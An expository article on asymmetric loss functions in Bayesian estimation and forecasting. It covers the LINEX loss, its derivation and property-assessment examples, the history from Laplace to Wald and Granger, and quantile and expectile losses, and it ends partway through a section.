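# Asymmetric Loss Functions, LINEX and Inference Guided by the Cost of Errors

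## Losses, posteriors and best estimates

An asymmetric loss function assigns a larger loss to an error in one direction than to an equal error in the other. Statisticians and economists need such functions when they must reduce an uncertain belief to a single estimate or forecast that somebody will act on. The best-known example, LINEX, came from the economist Hal Varian's work on property-tax assessment in the 1970s, but the underlying idea is much older.

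In everyday situations, errors of the same size can have different costs. In *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, the econometrician Clive Granger (1999) gives the examples of a traveller who reaches the airport ten minutes early or ten minutes late, a computer that is 10% too big or too small for its usual task, and a lecture room with 20 seats too many or too few.

A traveller has to guess how long the journey to the airport will take. If she guesses too high she waits at the gate, and if she guesses too low she misses the plane. Even if she knows the average journey time exactly, she should allow more than that, because otherwise she would be late on about half of all days. How much extra time she should allow depends on how much journey times vary, which a probability distribution describes, and on how much worse a missed flight is than a wait, which a loss function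 describes.

### Definitions

Write θ for the unknown true value and d for the estimate. The error is Δ = d − θ, so a positive error is an overestimate. (Granger, like many forecasters, subtracts the other way round, and the signs in that literature need flipping.)

A loss function gives the cost of reporting d when the truth is θ. In the simplest case, the cost depends only on the error Δ and is written L(Δ), where L(0) = 0 and L never falls as the error grows in either direction. The loss is symmetric if L(−Δ) = L(Δ). Granger notes that real costs may also vary with the date, the level of the series or the state of the economy.

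The posterior distribution, p(θ | x), holds the probabilities of the possible values of θ after someone has seen data x. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to the prior probability of each value times the probability of the data under that value:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

A forecaster cares about a future observation y instead, and so needs the predictive distribution, which averages over the values that θ might have:

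p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | x) dθ

The posterior predictive distribution for y is usually wider than a distribution that treats θ as known, because it includes uncertainty about θ as well as the random variation in y.

Expected loss is the average cost of an estimate, with each possible truth weighted by its posterior probability:

E[L(d − θ) | x] = ∫ L(d − θ) p(θ | x) dθ

The Bayes estimate is the d that minimizes this average. For a forecast, y replaces θ and the predictive distribution replaces the posterior.

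All of that holds the data fixed and averages over possible truths. Statisticians also do the reverse, and judge a rule δ, which turns any data x into an estimate δ(x), by how it would perform over repeated samples for one fixed truth. The risk of the rule is its average loss over those samples, and its bias is its average error:

R(θ, δ) = E[L(δ(x) − θ) | θ]  
bias = E[δ(x) | θ] − θ

A rule is inadmissible if some other rule has risk that is never higher and is somewhere lower.

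Suppose x is a single measurement equal to θ plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The rule "report x" has bias 0 and risk 1 whatever θ is. The rule "report x + 1" has bias 1 and risk 2 everywhere, so it is inadmissible. The rule "report x/2" has bias −θ/2 and risk (1 + θ²)/4, which is lower than the risk of "report x" when θ is within about 1.73 of zero and higher outside that range, so neither rule dominates the other. But x/2 is the Bayes estimate for someone whose prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A Bayes estimate can therefore be biased over repeated samples even when the loss is symmetric. This bias is different from the deliberate bias that an asymmetric loss produces.

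Choosing the Bayes estimate for every possible data set also minimises the risk averaged over the prior. If only one rule achieves that minimum, it must be admissible, because any other rule whose risk was never higher would have an average risk no higher, and so would also achieve the minimum. This argument requires the prior probabilities to total one and the average risk to be finite.

### Why squared error picks the mean and absolute error the median

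Where the loss is smooth, the best estimate sits where a small nudge up or down makes no difference to the expected loss. In symbols, with L′ for the slope of the loss,

E[L′(d − θ)] = 0

Squared error, L = Δ², has slope 2Δ. The condition then requires an expected error of zero, and that happens only when d equals the mean of the distribution, m. Expanding the square gives the same answer with a bonus:

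E[(d − θ)²] = Var(θ) + (d − m)²

The first term is the variance of the belief, which does not depend on d. The second is the extra expected loss from reporting a value other than the mean.

Absolute error, L = |Δ|, has slope +1 for overestimates and −1 for underestimates, whatever their size. Raising the estimate d slightly therefore increases the loss from each overestimate and reduces the loss from each underestimate by the same amount. This lowers the expected loss as long as more posterior probability lies above d than below it, so the best estimate is the posterior median.

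Suppose the belief is lopsided, and the unknown is 0, 1 or 5 with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The mean is 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.6. The median is 1, because the cumulative probability is 0.40 at 0 and passes one half at 1. Here are the expected losses for four possible reports.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the most probable value) | 6.60 | 1.60 |
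| 1 (the median) | 4.40 | 1.40 |
| 1.6 (the mean) | 4.04 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 15.60 | 3.40 |

The formula for squared error holds here, since the variance is 4.04 and reporting 1 instead of the mean, 1.6, adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the expected loss. Under absolute error, the expected loss changes by 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 per unit as the report moves from 0 to 1, and by 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50 per unit as it moves from 1 to 5, so it is smallest at 1.

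Changing the 5 to a 50 raises the mean to 12.85 but leaves the median at 1, because only the mean depends on how far away that value is. The median is the better estimate if being wrong by 49 is 49 times as bad as being wrong by 1, and the mean is better if it is about 2,400 times as bad. The probabilities don't determine which of these is true, or whether overestimates are worse than underestimates. If overestimates are twice as bad per unit as underestimates, the best report drops from 1 to 0 with the belief unchanged.

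### Errors as losses, from Laplace to Wald

Pierre-Simon Laplace proved the median result in 1774, in a memoir that Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes as arguably the most influential article on mathematical statistics before 1800. Laplace had three observations of the time of one event and wanted the best single time to report. He considered two criteria. One was the instant that the true time is equally likely to precede or follow, and the other was the instant that minimises the sum of the possible errors, each multiplied by its probability. Gill (2021), in *Laplace's "Memoire sur la Probabilite des Causes par le Evenemens." (1774)*, restates the second in modern terms as minimising posterior expected loss, and shows how Laplace proved that both criteria give the same instant.

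By the 1820 edition of his treatise on probability, Laplace was explicitly describing errors as losses. In *De la probabilité des erreurs des résultes moyens d'un grand nombre d'observations*, he treats every error, positive or negative, as "a real loss in the game", to be averaged as a gambler would. He also rejects the practice of reporting the most probable value, the peak of the curve, because he thinks the theory of probability plainly points to the median.

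In practice Laplace could rarely compute that median, because he did not know the distribution of individual errors. He therefore assumed a large number of observations. The error of any weighted combination of them is then nearly normally distributed, and the combination with the smallest expected absolute error is the one whose error distribution is narrowest. The method of least squares gives the same weights, even though Laplace judged errors by their absolute size. He added that minimising other functions of the errors would produce nonlinear equations, which would be impractical to solve with many observations.

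Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805 as a way to reconcile more observations than there were unknowns. Sheynin (2014), in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, points out that Legendre spoke of minimising squared errors when he was minimising squared residuals, the gaps between the observations and the fitted values. Minimising squared residuals fits a model to data, whereas minimising expected squared error chooses a number to report, given a belief about the unknown quantity.

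Carl Friedrich Gauss supplied the argument about expected error in 1823. He had first defended least squares as the method that yields the most probable values. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gauss, Carl Friedrich* records that he now preferred a measure of loss that covers the whole range of errors. He chose the squared error. Stephen Portnoy, a statistician at the University of Illinois, quotes his explanation in Significance's *The shock of the mean* (2018). Gauss asks whether an error twice as large is as tolerable as the smaller error made twice, or worse. He answers that mathematics cannot settle the question, which can be decided "only by an arbitrary decision". He considered Laplace's absolute error "no less arbitrary than mine" and harder to handle analytically.

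Portnoy thinks Gauss gave up too much by rejecting absolute error, which is a more natural loss because it has the same units as the measurement. Linear programming has since removed the computational objection to it. He attributes the mean's dominance to convenience, the normal approximation and Gauss's reputation. That seems right as history, though convenience mattered to people who solved their equations by hand. Sheynin is similarly harsh on Laplace, whose method he finds "barely useful" because it needed numerous observations and normal errors. Neither Gauss nor Laplace penalized errors in one direction more than the other. Laplace's chapter considers observations whose errors fall more often on one side, but still bases the loss on the size of the error, ignoring its sign.

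Abraham Wald set out the general theory in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). In his scheme, a statistical problem consists of the possible truths, the available decisions and a loss for each combination of the two, and the statistician compares rules by their risk. The user supplies the loss, just as they supply the data, and it need not be symmetric or smooth.

### Granger and the survival of the mean

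Forecasters mostly kept using squared error. In 1999 Granger wrote that the overwhelming majority of forecasting work used it, "largely for mathematical convenience". Whether this does harm depends on how often the mean is the right forecast even when squared error is the wrong loss. Granger had addressed that question thirty years earlier.

Granger's 1969 paper, *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, starts from the premise that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. It gives two theorems on when a forecaster can still report the mean even if the loss is not quadratic, which Tilmann Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) restates. Both theorems assume a symmetric loss with its minimum at zero error, and a distribution that is symmetric about its centre m. Theorem 1 also assumes that the loss is convex,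 meaning that each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before. Theorem 2 replaces convexity with two other assumptions: the distribution has a continuous density with a single peak, and the loss never decreases as the error grows, which is part of Granger's definition of a cost function.

The convex case has a short proof. By symmetry, reporting m + t and reporting m − t have the same expected loss for any t. The expected loss is a convex function of the report, because it is an average of convex functions, so its value at the midpoint m cannot exceed its value at m + t or m − t. Therefore, no report has a lower expected loss than m.

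If the posterior is symmetric with a single peak at m, then m is the best estimate under any symmetric loss that never falls as errors grow. One such loss is the pass–fail loss, which is 0 for errors up to some size c and 1 for larger errors. Its expected value is the probability outside an interval of width 2c centred on the estimate, which is smallest when the estimate is m. Apart from details at the jumps, every other loss of this kind is a weighted sum of pass–fail losses with different values of c, so m is best for it too.

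Without both extra conditions, a symmetric loss and a symmetric distribution are not enough to guarantee the result. Suppose the truth is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is the square root of the absolute error. Reporting the mean, 0, always gives an error of 1 and therefore a loss of 1. Reporting 1 gives a loss of 0 half the time and √2 the other half, for an average of about 0.71. When the loss from a large error is only slightly greater than the loss from a moderate one, risking the large error for a chance of being exactly right can lower the expected loss. In this example, the mean has the highest expected loss of any estimate between the two possible values.

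The example also shows a slip in Granger's 1999 restatement, which replaces convexity with the requirement that the cost rise strictly as the error grows. The square-root loss meets that requirement, but the mean is still not the best estimate, because the loss is not convex. Spreading each of the two possibilities over a narrow band gives the example a proper density without changing the ranking.

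Squared error selects the mean of any distribution with a finite variance, whatever its shape. Under any other symmetric loss, whether the mean is the best report depends on the distribution's shape. In the three-point example, switching to absolute error moved the best report from 1.6 to 1. Symmetry also depends on the scale of measurement. A cost that treats doubling and halving alike is symmetric in the logarithm of a price but asymmetric in dollars. Granger finds it implausible that anyone would have the same cost function for a variable and for its logarithm or square, and complains that academic and professional reports commonly assume this.

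For asymmetric losses, the 1969 paper proposes keeping the usual predictor and adding a constant to it. Granger calls this "useful, although suboptimal", and gives a simple expression for the constant when the cost is linear on each side with different slopes. The adjustment stays the same even when circumstances change. By 1999 he wanted forecasters to provide more than a published mean, which serves only users whose costs are quadratic or who meet conditions like those of the theorems. Everyone else needs the whole predictive distribution to work out the best number for their own costs.

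## The LINEX loss and its Bayes estimate

Granger's constant shifts every forecast by the same amount, however uncertain the forecaster is. Six years after Granger proposed it, Hal Varian published a loss function whose correction grows with the uncertainty. It appeared in *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975), a chapter in a volume honouring the statistician Leonard J. Savage. The function is called LINEX, short for "linear-exponential".

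### Two ways to misvalue a house

A tax assessor has to put a value on houses that nobody has bought recently. If the valuation is too low, the town collects too little tax, and the lost revenue is proportional to the error. At a tax rate of 1%, undervaluing a house by $20,000 costs the town $200 a year, and undervaluing it by $40,000 costs $400. If the valuation is too high, the owner may appeal, and the town must pay for hearings, staff and lawyers. A larger overvaluation gives the owner more reason to appeal and to persist, so this cost can rise faster than the error. Varian's function has both features because it is nearly linear for large underestimates and nearly exponential for large overestimates.

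Doerner and Ihlanfeldt (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Property Tax Appeals Process*, report that property tax appeals have increased dramatically, at significant cost to local governments. Most over-assessed homeowners who appeal win a reduction, but so do some homeowners whose valuations were not too high, which means that a correct valuation can also lead to a costly appeal.

None of this requires the cost to grow exponentially. The expected cost of an appeal is its probability times its cost if it happens. Once an appeal is nearly certain, its probability can barely rise, so a further increase in the valuation adds only to the sum in dispute and perhaps to the legal bill. An exponential curve can therefore fit the assessor's costs only over a limited range of errors, if at all.

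Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, studied a similar problem, in which an estate agent values houses for sellers. If the agent's figure is too low, the owner may lose money. If it is too high, the house may sell slowly or not at all. A serious error might also lead to a negligence claim, so the agent's loss can exceed the amount of the error. Cain and Janssen asked one agent to estimate the typical loss in a series of hypothetical cases. They found that simple curves, with different coefficients for overestimates and underestimates, described the answers adequately over a fairly broad range of errors. They add that Varian had reached a similar conclusion about LINEX, in an application where the consequences of an error are easier to define.

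### What each part of the formula does

LINEX loss is

L(Δ) = b(e^{aΔ} − aΔ − 1), with b > 0 and a ≠ 0

Suppose a is positive, as it is for the assessor. The exponential term, e^{aΔ}, grows without limit as overestimates get larger and shrinks towards zero as underestimates get larger. For a large underestimate, the loss is therefore close to b(a|Δ| − 1), which rises linearly by ab for each unit of error.

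The linear term also matters near zero. The exponential curve slopes upwards there, so on its own it would make a small underestimate cheaper than a correct answer. Subtracting aΔ cancels the slope, and subtracting 1 makes the loss zero when the error is zero. Giles and Giles (1991), in *Preliminary-Test Estimation of the Regression Scale Parameter*, explain this by starting from a more general form, which in the present notation is

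be^{aΔ} − cΔ − b

The slope of the loss is abe^{aΔ} − c, which is zero at Δ = 0 only if c = ab. Since the curve bends upwards everywhere, Δ = 0 is then its only minimum.

In the assessor's case, we can read the two terms as items in the town's budget. The linear term is tax revenue, which falls with undervaluation and rises with overvaluation, dollar by dollar. The exponential term is the cost of disputes. The condition c = ab then means that, at the correct valuation, one more dollar of assessed value adds as much to expected dispute costs as to tax revenue. We impose this condition because a loss function should be smallest when the estimate is right, though actual revenue and dispute costs may not satisfy it.

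The sign of a determines whether overestimation or underestimation gives the larger loss, and its size determines how quickly the asymmetry grows with the error. The formula depends on a only through the product aΔ, so one table covers every positive a. The losses below are for b = 1, and the last column gives a squared-error loss for comparison.

| Size of aΔ | Loss from an overestimate | Loss from an equal underestimate | Ratio | a²Δ²/2 |
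|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0052 | 0.0048 | 1.07 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.107 | 1.40 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.718 | 0.368 | 1.95 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 1.14 | 3.87 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 49.6 | 3.02 | 16.4 | 8.00 |

Under LINEX, overestimating and underestimating by the same amount produce nearly equal losses when the error is small, but the gap widens as the error grows. Suppose an assessor thinks that overvaluing a house by $10,000 is twice as bad as undervaluing it by $10,000. The matching value of a is about 0.000104 per dollar, which makes overvaluing a house by $40,000 about 18 times as bad as undervaluing it by $40,000. The assessor may not agree with that, so it's worth checking a proposed a at several sizes of error before using it.

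The loss from a large overestimate is also very sensitive to *a*. Sousa (2023), in *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function*, compares the loss from an overestimate of 4 units at two values of *a*. The loss is 20.3 when *a* is 0.8 and 49.6 when *a* is 1, so a 25% increase in *a* multiplies the loss by more than 2.4.

The parameter a has units. If the error is in dollars, a is measured per dollar, and switching to thousands of dollars multiplies it by 1,000. A value of a therefore means little until one knows the scale of the quantity and how uncertain it is. The parameter b scales the loss, so doubling b doubles the loss from every error. This matters for a budget but, as Sousa notes, does not change which estimate is best.

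Negative values of *a* suit problems in which underestimating is worse than overestimating. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) gives the example of predicting how high a river will crest after extreme rainfall. A more negative *a* produces a higher, more cautious prediction. Giles and Giles use negative values when estimating the variance of the random errors in a regression. Underestimating that variance makes standard errors too small, so effects tend to appear "significant" too easily. They consider this worse than the excessive caution that comes from overestimating the variance, and try values of −0.5, −2 and −5. They measure the estimation error as a fraction of the true variance, so their *a* has no units.

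For small errors, LINEX is almost the same as squared error. The exponential expands as

e^{aΔ} = 1 + aΔ + a²Δ²/2 + a³Δ³/6 + …

The other two terms of the formula cancel 1 + aΔ, leaving ba²Δ²/2 as the leading term. The first term that depends on the sign of the error is the cubic one. The quadratic approximation requires the product aΔ to be small, although it is often described as the limit for small a. With a = 0.01, it is accurate for errors of 5 but not for errors of 500. If a goes to zero while b stays fixed, the loss becomes quadratic in shape but also goes to zero. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) avoids this by dividing the formula by the square of the asymmetry parameter, so that the limit is half the squared error.

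### Deriving the best estimate

Varian had already given the best estimate for a normal distribution. In *Bayesian Estimation and Prediction Using Asymmetric Loss Functions*, Zellner (1986) developed this into a general method. He derived the best estimators and predictors under LINEX loss for several well-known statistical models. He also calculated their risks, for fixed parameter values and averaged over a prior, and compared them with those of the usual estimators. He showed that some of the usual estimators, including the sample mean, are inadmissible under LINEX loss.

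The derivation is short because the exponential of a difference splits into a product: e^{a(d−θ)} = e^{ad}e^{−aθ}. The first factor contains only the estimate and the second only the unknown. Averaging the loss over the posterior therefore gives

E[L(d − θ)] = b(e^{ad} E[e^{−aθ}] − a(d − E[θ]) − 1)

Differentiating with respect to d and setting the slope to zero gives

ab(e^{ad} E[e^{−aθ}] − 1) = 0

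so e^{ad} must equal 1/E[e^{−aθ}]. Taking natural logarithms and dividing by a gives the Bayes estimate:

d* = −(1/a) log E[e^{−aθ}]

The second derivative, a²be^{ad}E[e^{−aθ}], is positive for every d, so this is the only minimum. The derivation requires E[e^{−aθ}] to be finite, and some distributions do not satisfy this. For a forecast, y replaces θ.

The estimate d* is a kind of average, found by converting each possible value θ to e^{−aθ}, averaging the results with the posterior probabilities as weights, and converting the average back to the original scale. It therefore always lies between the smallest and largest possible values of θ, as *Invariant Measures as Estimators* notes. When a is positive, the conversion gives low values of θ more influence, so d* is below the posterior mean, while a negative a puts d* above it.

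Substituting e^{−ad*} for E[e^{−aθ}] in the expected loss and rearranging gives a useful result:

E[L(d − θ)] = ab(E[θ] − d*) + L(d − d*)

The first term is the smallest expected loss that anyone with this belief can achieve. The second is the extra expected loss from reporting d instead of d*, and it equals the LINEX loss of the gap between them. Expected squared error splits into the same two parts, but under LINEX, missing d* in the more heavily penalized direction adds more expected loss than missing it by the same amount in the other direction.

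### The normal case

Suppose the posterior is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Finding E[e^{−aθ}] means integrating e^{−aθ} times the normal density, and the combined exponent is

−aθ − (θ − μ)²/(2σ²)

Completing the square turns this into

−(θ − μ + aσ²)²/(2σ²) − aμ + a²σ²/2

The first part is the exponent of another normal density, with mean μ − aσ² and the same variance, so it integrates to 1 once the usual constant is included. The rest does not depend on θ. Therefore

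E[e^{−aθ}] = e^{−aμ + a²σ²/2}

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −1/a gives

d* = μ − aσ²/2

The smallest expected loss is ab times the gap between the mean and d*, or ba²σ²/2. Reporting the mean instead of d* gives an expected loss of b(e^{a²σ²/2} − 1).

Take a belief with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and set b to 1.

| a | Best estimate | Expected loss at the best estimate | Expected loss at the mean |
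|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 4.5 | about 89 |

Comparisons make sense only within a row, because raising a with b fixed increases the loss from every error. At a = 0.01 the correction is hardly worth making. At a = 0.1 it lowers the expected loss by about 23%, and at a = 0.3 reporting the mean gives an expected loss about 20 times the minimum.

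Most of that loss of 89 comes from rare, very large overestimates. When the report is 100 and a is 0.3, the exponential term averages about 90. Half of that average comes from cases where θ is below 70, which have a probability of only about 1 in 740. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on the lower tail of the distribution, which few data sets have enough observations to check.

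Cain and Janssen point out that the correction is proportional to the variance, not the standard deviation. If the standard deviation in the example doubles to 20 while a stays at 0.1, the correction rises from 5 to 20, and the best estimate falls to 80. Measured in standard deviations, the correction is aσ/2. The product aσ is a better guide than a alone to whether the asymmetry matters, because it has no units and, for a normal belief, determines the proportion of the expected loss that the correction removes.

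Zellner's *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts* (1986) applies the result to regression, which is also the natural method for valuing houses from their characteristics. Suppose the random errors are normal with known variance τ², and the forecaster starts with no useful prior information about the coefficients. The predictive distribution is then normal, its mean is the ordinary least-squares forecast, and its variance is

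v = τ²[1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x]

Here x lists the characteristics of the new house and X lists those of the houses in the sample. The best forecast is the least-squares forecast minus av/2. The second term in the brackets reflects uncertainty about the coefficients and is larger for houses unlike those in the sample. When a is positive, this adjustment therefore lowers the valuation more for an unusual house than for a typical one.

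Some authors measure the error in the opposite direction, which can change the meaning of a. Zellner and Sousa both subtract the true value from the estimate. So does *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress Strength Reliability* (2026), which estimates the reliability of systems with several components and describes LINEX as "quite widely used in Bayesian inference". Cain and Janssen subtract the prediction from the actual price, but they also put a minus sign in the exponent, so a positive a still penalizes overestimates more heavily. If an author reverses the error without changing the exponent, a positive a penalizes underestimates more heavily, and the best estimate for a normal belief becomes μ + aσ²/2. Whatever the notation, the correction should move the estimate away from the error with the larger loss.

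### How much the correction changes in practice

The correction can be small even when the costs are real and asymmetric. Cain and Janssen fitted a LINEX curve to their estate agent's answers and obtained a = 0.0000212 per dollar and b = 258,500. With these values, overvaluing a house by $20,000 costs about $26,900, compared with about $20,300 for undervaluing it by the same amount. They also fitted a regression to the sale prices of 133 single-storey houses, which averaged about $110,000, and its errors had a standard deviation of $8,498.

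If the prediction errors are normal with that standard deviation, the best valuation is about $770 below the mean. This correction lowers the expected loss from about $4,229 to about $4,195, a saving of $34 per house, or 0.8%. The product aσ is only 0.18 here, compared with 3 in the last row of the table above. For this agent, a better price model would have been worth much more than a better loss function. Halving the standard deviation would reduce the expected loss by roughly three quarters.

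More data also shrink the correction when the aim is to estimate a fixed quantity. Suppose each measurement has a standard deviation of 10, a is 0.3, and the prior carries little information. After one measurement, the correction is 15. After 100 measurements, the posterior variance has dropped from 100 to 1 and the correction is 0.15, well below the posterior standard deviation of 1. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* shows more generally that changing from squared error to LINEX leaves the leading term of the estimate unchanged and affects only the next one. In forecasting, the predictive variance and the correction do not go to zero, because the price of the next house still varies around its predicted mean however many sales an assessor has studied.

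### Beliefs that are not normal

The three-point belief from the previous section, with values 0, 1 and 5 and probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, is far from normal. For a = 1, the calculation is

E[e^{−θ}] = 0.40 + 0.35e^{−1} + 0.25e^{−5} ≈ 0.530  
d* = −log 0.530 ≈ 0.63

For a = −1, it is

E[e^{θ}] = 0.40 + 0.35e + 0.25e⁵ ≈ 38.5  
d* = log 38.5 ≈ 3.65

The mean is 1.6, so the first estimate is about 1 below it and the second is about 2 above it. The upward correction is larger because the belief has a long upper tail. The value 5 contributes almost nothing to the first average and nearly all of the second.

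| a | −10 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 4.86 | 3.65 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

As *a* approaches zero, the estimate approaches the mean. As *a* becomes very large in either direction, the estimate approaches the lowest or highest possible value, however improbable, so using an extreme *a* amounts to planning for the worst case.

The normal formula can go badly wrong here. The variance of this belief is 4.04, so for a = 1 the formula gives 1.6 − 2.02 = −0.42, which is below every possible value. For a = −1 it gives 3.62, which happens to be close to the right answer. The next term in the expansion shows what the normal formula omits:

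d* = μ − aσ²/2 + a²κ₃/6 − …

The symbol κ₃ stands for the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is zero for any symmetric distribution and about 8.1 here. At a = 0.1 the first two terms give 1.398, and adding the third gives 1.412, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places. At a = 1 and a = −1 the successive terms are too large for the first few to give a reliable approximation, and the accurate result at a = −1 is a coincidence.

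Sousa's application shows how far a small probability can move the estimate. It removes noise from a signal by representing the signal as a sum of short waves, called wavelets, and estimating the coefficient of each, which is the amount of that wave in the signal. Most of the coefficients are zero, so Sousa's prior gives a probability of 0.9 to exactly zero and spreads the rest symmetrically around it. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the observed coefficient is exactly 0. By symmetry, the posterior mean is also 0, and the posterior probability that the true coefficient is 0 is about 95%. Yet for a = 4 the LINEX estimate is −0.768. The remaining 5% includes some negative values, for which an estimate of 0 would be too high, and the loss grows exponentially with the size of an overestimate.

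That estimate is correct if the loss function is, but it is useless for removing noise, because the method is supposed to pull small observations towards zero. Sousa therefore uses values of a from 0.5 to 2.5, for which the rule still does so. This is sensible for the purpose, but it means that a is now adjusted until the estimates look right, rather than derived from the cost of errors.

### Why a linear term and an exponential

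Property tax gives one reason for combining a straight line with an exponential. In *Why LINEX (Linear Exponential) Loss Functions?*, Ramirez and Kreinovich give a mathematical reason that does not depend on the application. Their example is a refrigerator, where a temperature slightly below the target rarely does harm, but one above it can spoil the food. A quadratic loss cannot represent this difference, so they look for the simplest alternative that keeps one of its convenient properties.

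Every quadratic function is a combination of three simpler functions: 1, x and x². If someone measures x from a different starting point, x becomes x + x₀, and

(x + x₀)² = x² + 2x₀x + x₀²

is still a combination of the same three functions. Ramirez and Kreinovich call this property shift-invariance. They ask which other sets of three smooth functions, f₁, f₂ and f₃, have it. The requirement is that each shifted function be a combination of the original three, with coefficients that depend only on the size of the shift:

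fᵢ(x + x₀) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(x₀) fⱼ(x)

Choosing three values of x turns this into a set of linear equations for the coefficients. Their solution shows that the coefficients vary smoothly with x₀, which makes it legitimate to differentiate both sides with respect to x₀. Setting x₀ to zero afterwards gives

fᵢ′(x) = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ fⱼ(x)

where the numbers mᵢⱼ are constants. The slope of each function is therefore a fixed combination of the three functions themselves. The solutions of such equations are well known. They are combinations of terms of the form xᵏe^{λx}, where λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix of constants and powers of x above zero appear only when an eigenvalue is repeated.

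A 3 × 3 matrix has three eigenvalues, counting repeats. If all three are zero, the exponential factors equal 1 and the functions are 1, x and x², which gives the quadratic loss. If two are zero and the third is a nonzero number a, the functions are 1, x and e^{ax}. Requiring a minimum of zero at x = 0 then fixes the coefficients, as in Giles and Giles's argument, and gives LINEX.

The argument assumes that the loss is smooth, which excludes absolute error and every other loss with a corner at zero. It also assumes exactly three functions. Even under these assumptions, shift-invariance allows losses other than LINEX. For example, if one eigenvalue is zero and the other two have opposite signs, the functions are 1 and two exponentials, which can form a smooth, asymmetric loss that grows exponentially in both directions at different rates. Ramirez and Kreinovich prefer LINEX because it changes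 only one eigenvalue and so is the simplest departure from the quadratic. Their conclusion that this explains the practical success of LINEX is too strong, since there is no reason to expect the costs of errors for a refrigerator or a tax office to have few non-zero eigenvalues.

Shift-invariance explains why LINEX is easy to use. The expected loss of an estimate d is an average of copies of the loss function, each shifted by a possible value of θ. Each shifted copy is a combination of 1, d and e^{ad}, so their average is too, whatever the posterior. The expected loss therefore depends on the posterior only through E[θ] and E[e^{−aθ}], and only the second affects the best estimate.

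## Other asymmetric losses and what they estimate

Under LINEX, the gap between the losses from overestimating and underestimating widens as the error grows, but many losses do not follow that pattern. A baker who makes 20 loaves too many wastes twice as much as one who makes 10 too many, and a doctor who misjudges a patient's weight cares more about the percentage error than the error in kilograms. Other loss functions fit these cases better, and the best estimate under each is a different feature of the distribution.

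### Two slopes and quantiles

The simplest asymmetric loss is a straight line on each side of zero, with two different slopes:

L(Δ) = c₊Δ for an overestimate  
L(Δ) = c₋|Δ| for an underestimate

Suppose a loaf costs $1 to make, sells for $4 and is worthless the next day. Each unsold loaf costs the baker $1, and each missed sale costs $3 in profit, so c₊ is 1 and c₋ is 3.

Write F(d) for the probability that the truth is at or below d. Raising the estimate slightly adds c₊ per unit to the loss whenever the truth lies below d, and saves c₋ per unit whenever it lies above. These effects balance when

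c₊F(d) = c₋(1 − F(d))

which gives

F(d) = c₋/(c₊ + c₋)

The best estimate is therefore a quantile, the value with a given probability below it. For the baker that probability is 3/4, so she should bake enough to meet demand on three days out of four. With equal slopes the probability is one half and the estimate is the median. *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting* (Lee, 2007) calls this function the check loss, and economists also call it tick loss or lin-lin loss.

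Koenker and Bassett (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended this minimisation from a single sample to linear models, where the estimate depends on other variables. An assessor can use their method to estimate, say, the price below which 40% of houses with given characteristics will sell, without assuming that prices are normally distributed.

The result also holds for some losses that are not made of straight lines. If g is any increasing function, replacing the error d − θ with g(d) − g(θ) leaves the best estimate unchanged, because the 0.75 quantile of g(θ) is g applied to the 0.75 quantile of θ. Gneiting (2011) explains in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* that quantiles are optimal for this whole class of losses, and that the level depends on the relative costs of predicting too low and too high. The baker's answer would be the same if both her costs grew with the logarithm of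 the number of loaves, as long as their ratio stayed at three to one.

### Two weights and expectiles

Squared error can have two weights in the same way:

L(Δ) = c₊Δ² for an overestimate  
L(Δ) = c₋Δ² for an underestimate

Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

c₊E[(d − θ)₊] = c₋E[(θ − d)₊]

where (x)₊ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise. The quantile condition balances the probabilities of the two kinds of error, whereas this one balances their average sizes. Its solution is an expectile, at level c₋/(c₊ + c₋), and the mean is the expectile at level one half.

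Under the belief from the earlier sections, the unknown is 0, 1 or 5 with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If overestimates are penalized twice as heavily as underestimates, the level is 1/3. The quantile at that level is 0 and the expectile is about 1.11, compared with a mean of 1.6. Changing the 5 to a 50 leaves the quantile at 0 but raises the expectile to about 7.5, even though overestimates are still penalized more heavily. An expectile is a good choice only for someone who cares how far away the extreme values are and trusts the probabilities attached to them.

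Newey and Powell (1987) introduced expectiles in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*. They proposed fitting regressions with two-weight squared loss because the results resemble regression quantiles but are much easier to compute. They also used the fitted coefficients to test whether the errors have constant variance and a symmetric distribution. If the errors have the same distribution everywhere, changing the weights shifts the fitted line up or down without tilting it, so a tilt is evidence of a changing distribution.

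It is harder to say who has costs like these. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) answers by comparing a bet with an investment. A bettor stakes a fixed sum on an outcome exceeding some threshold and, if it does, collects the same payout whatever the margin. With a stake of $1 and a payout of $4, the bet is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1/4, or equivalently if the 0.75 quantile of the outcome is above the threshold.

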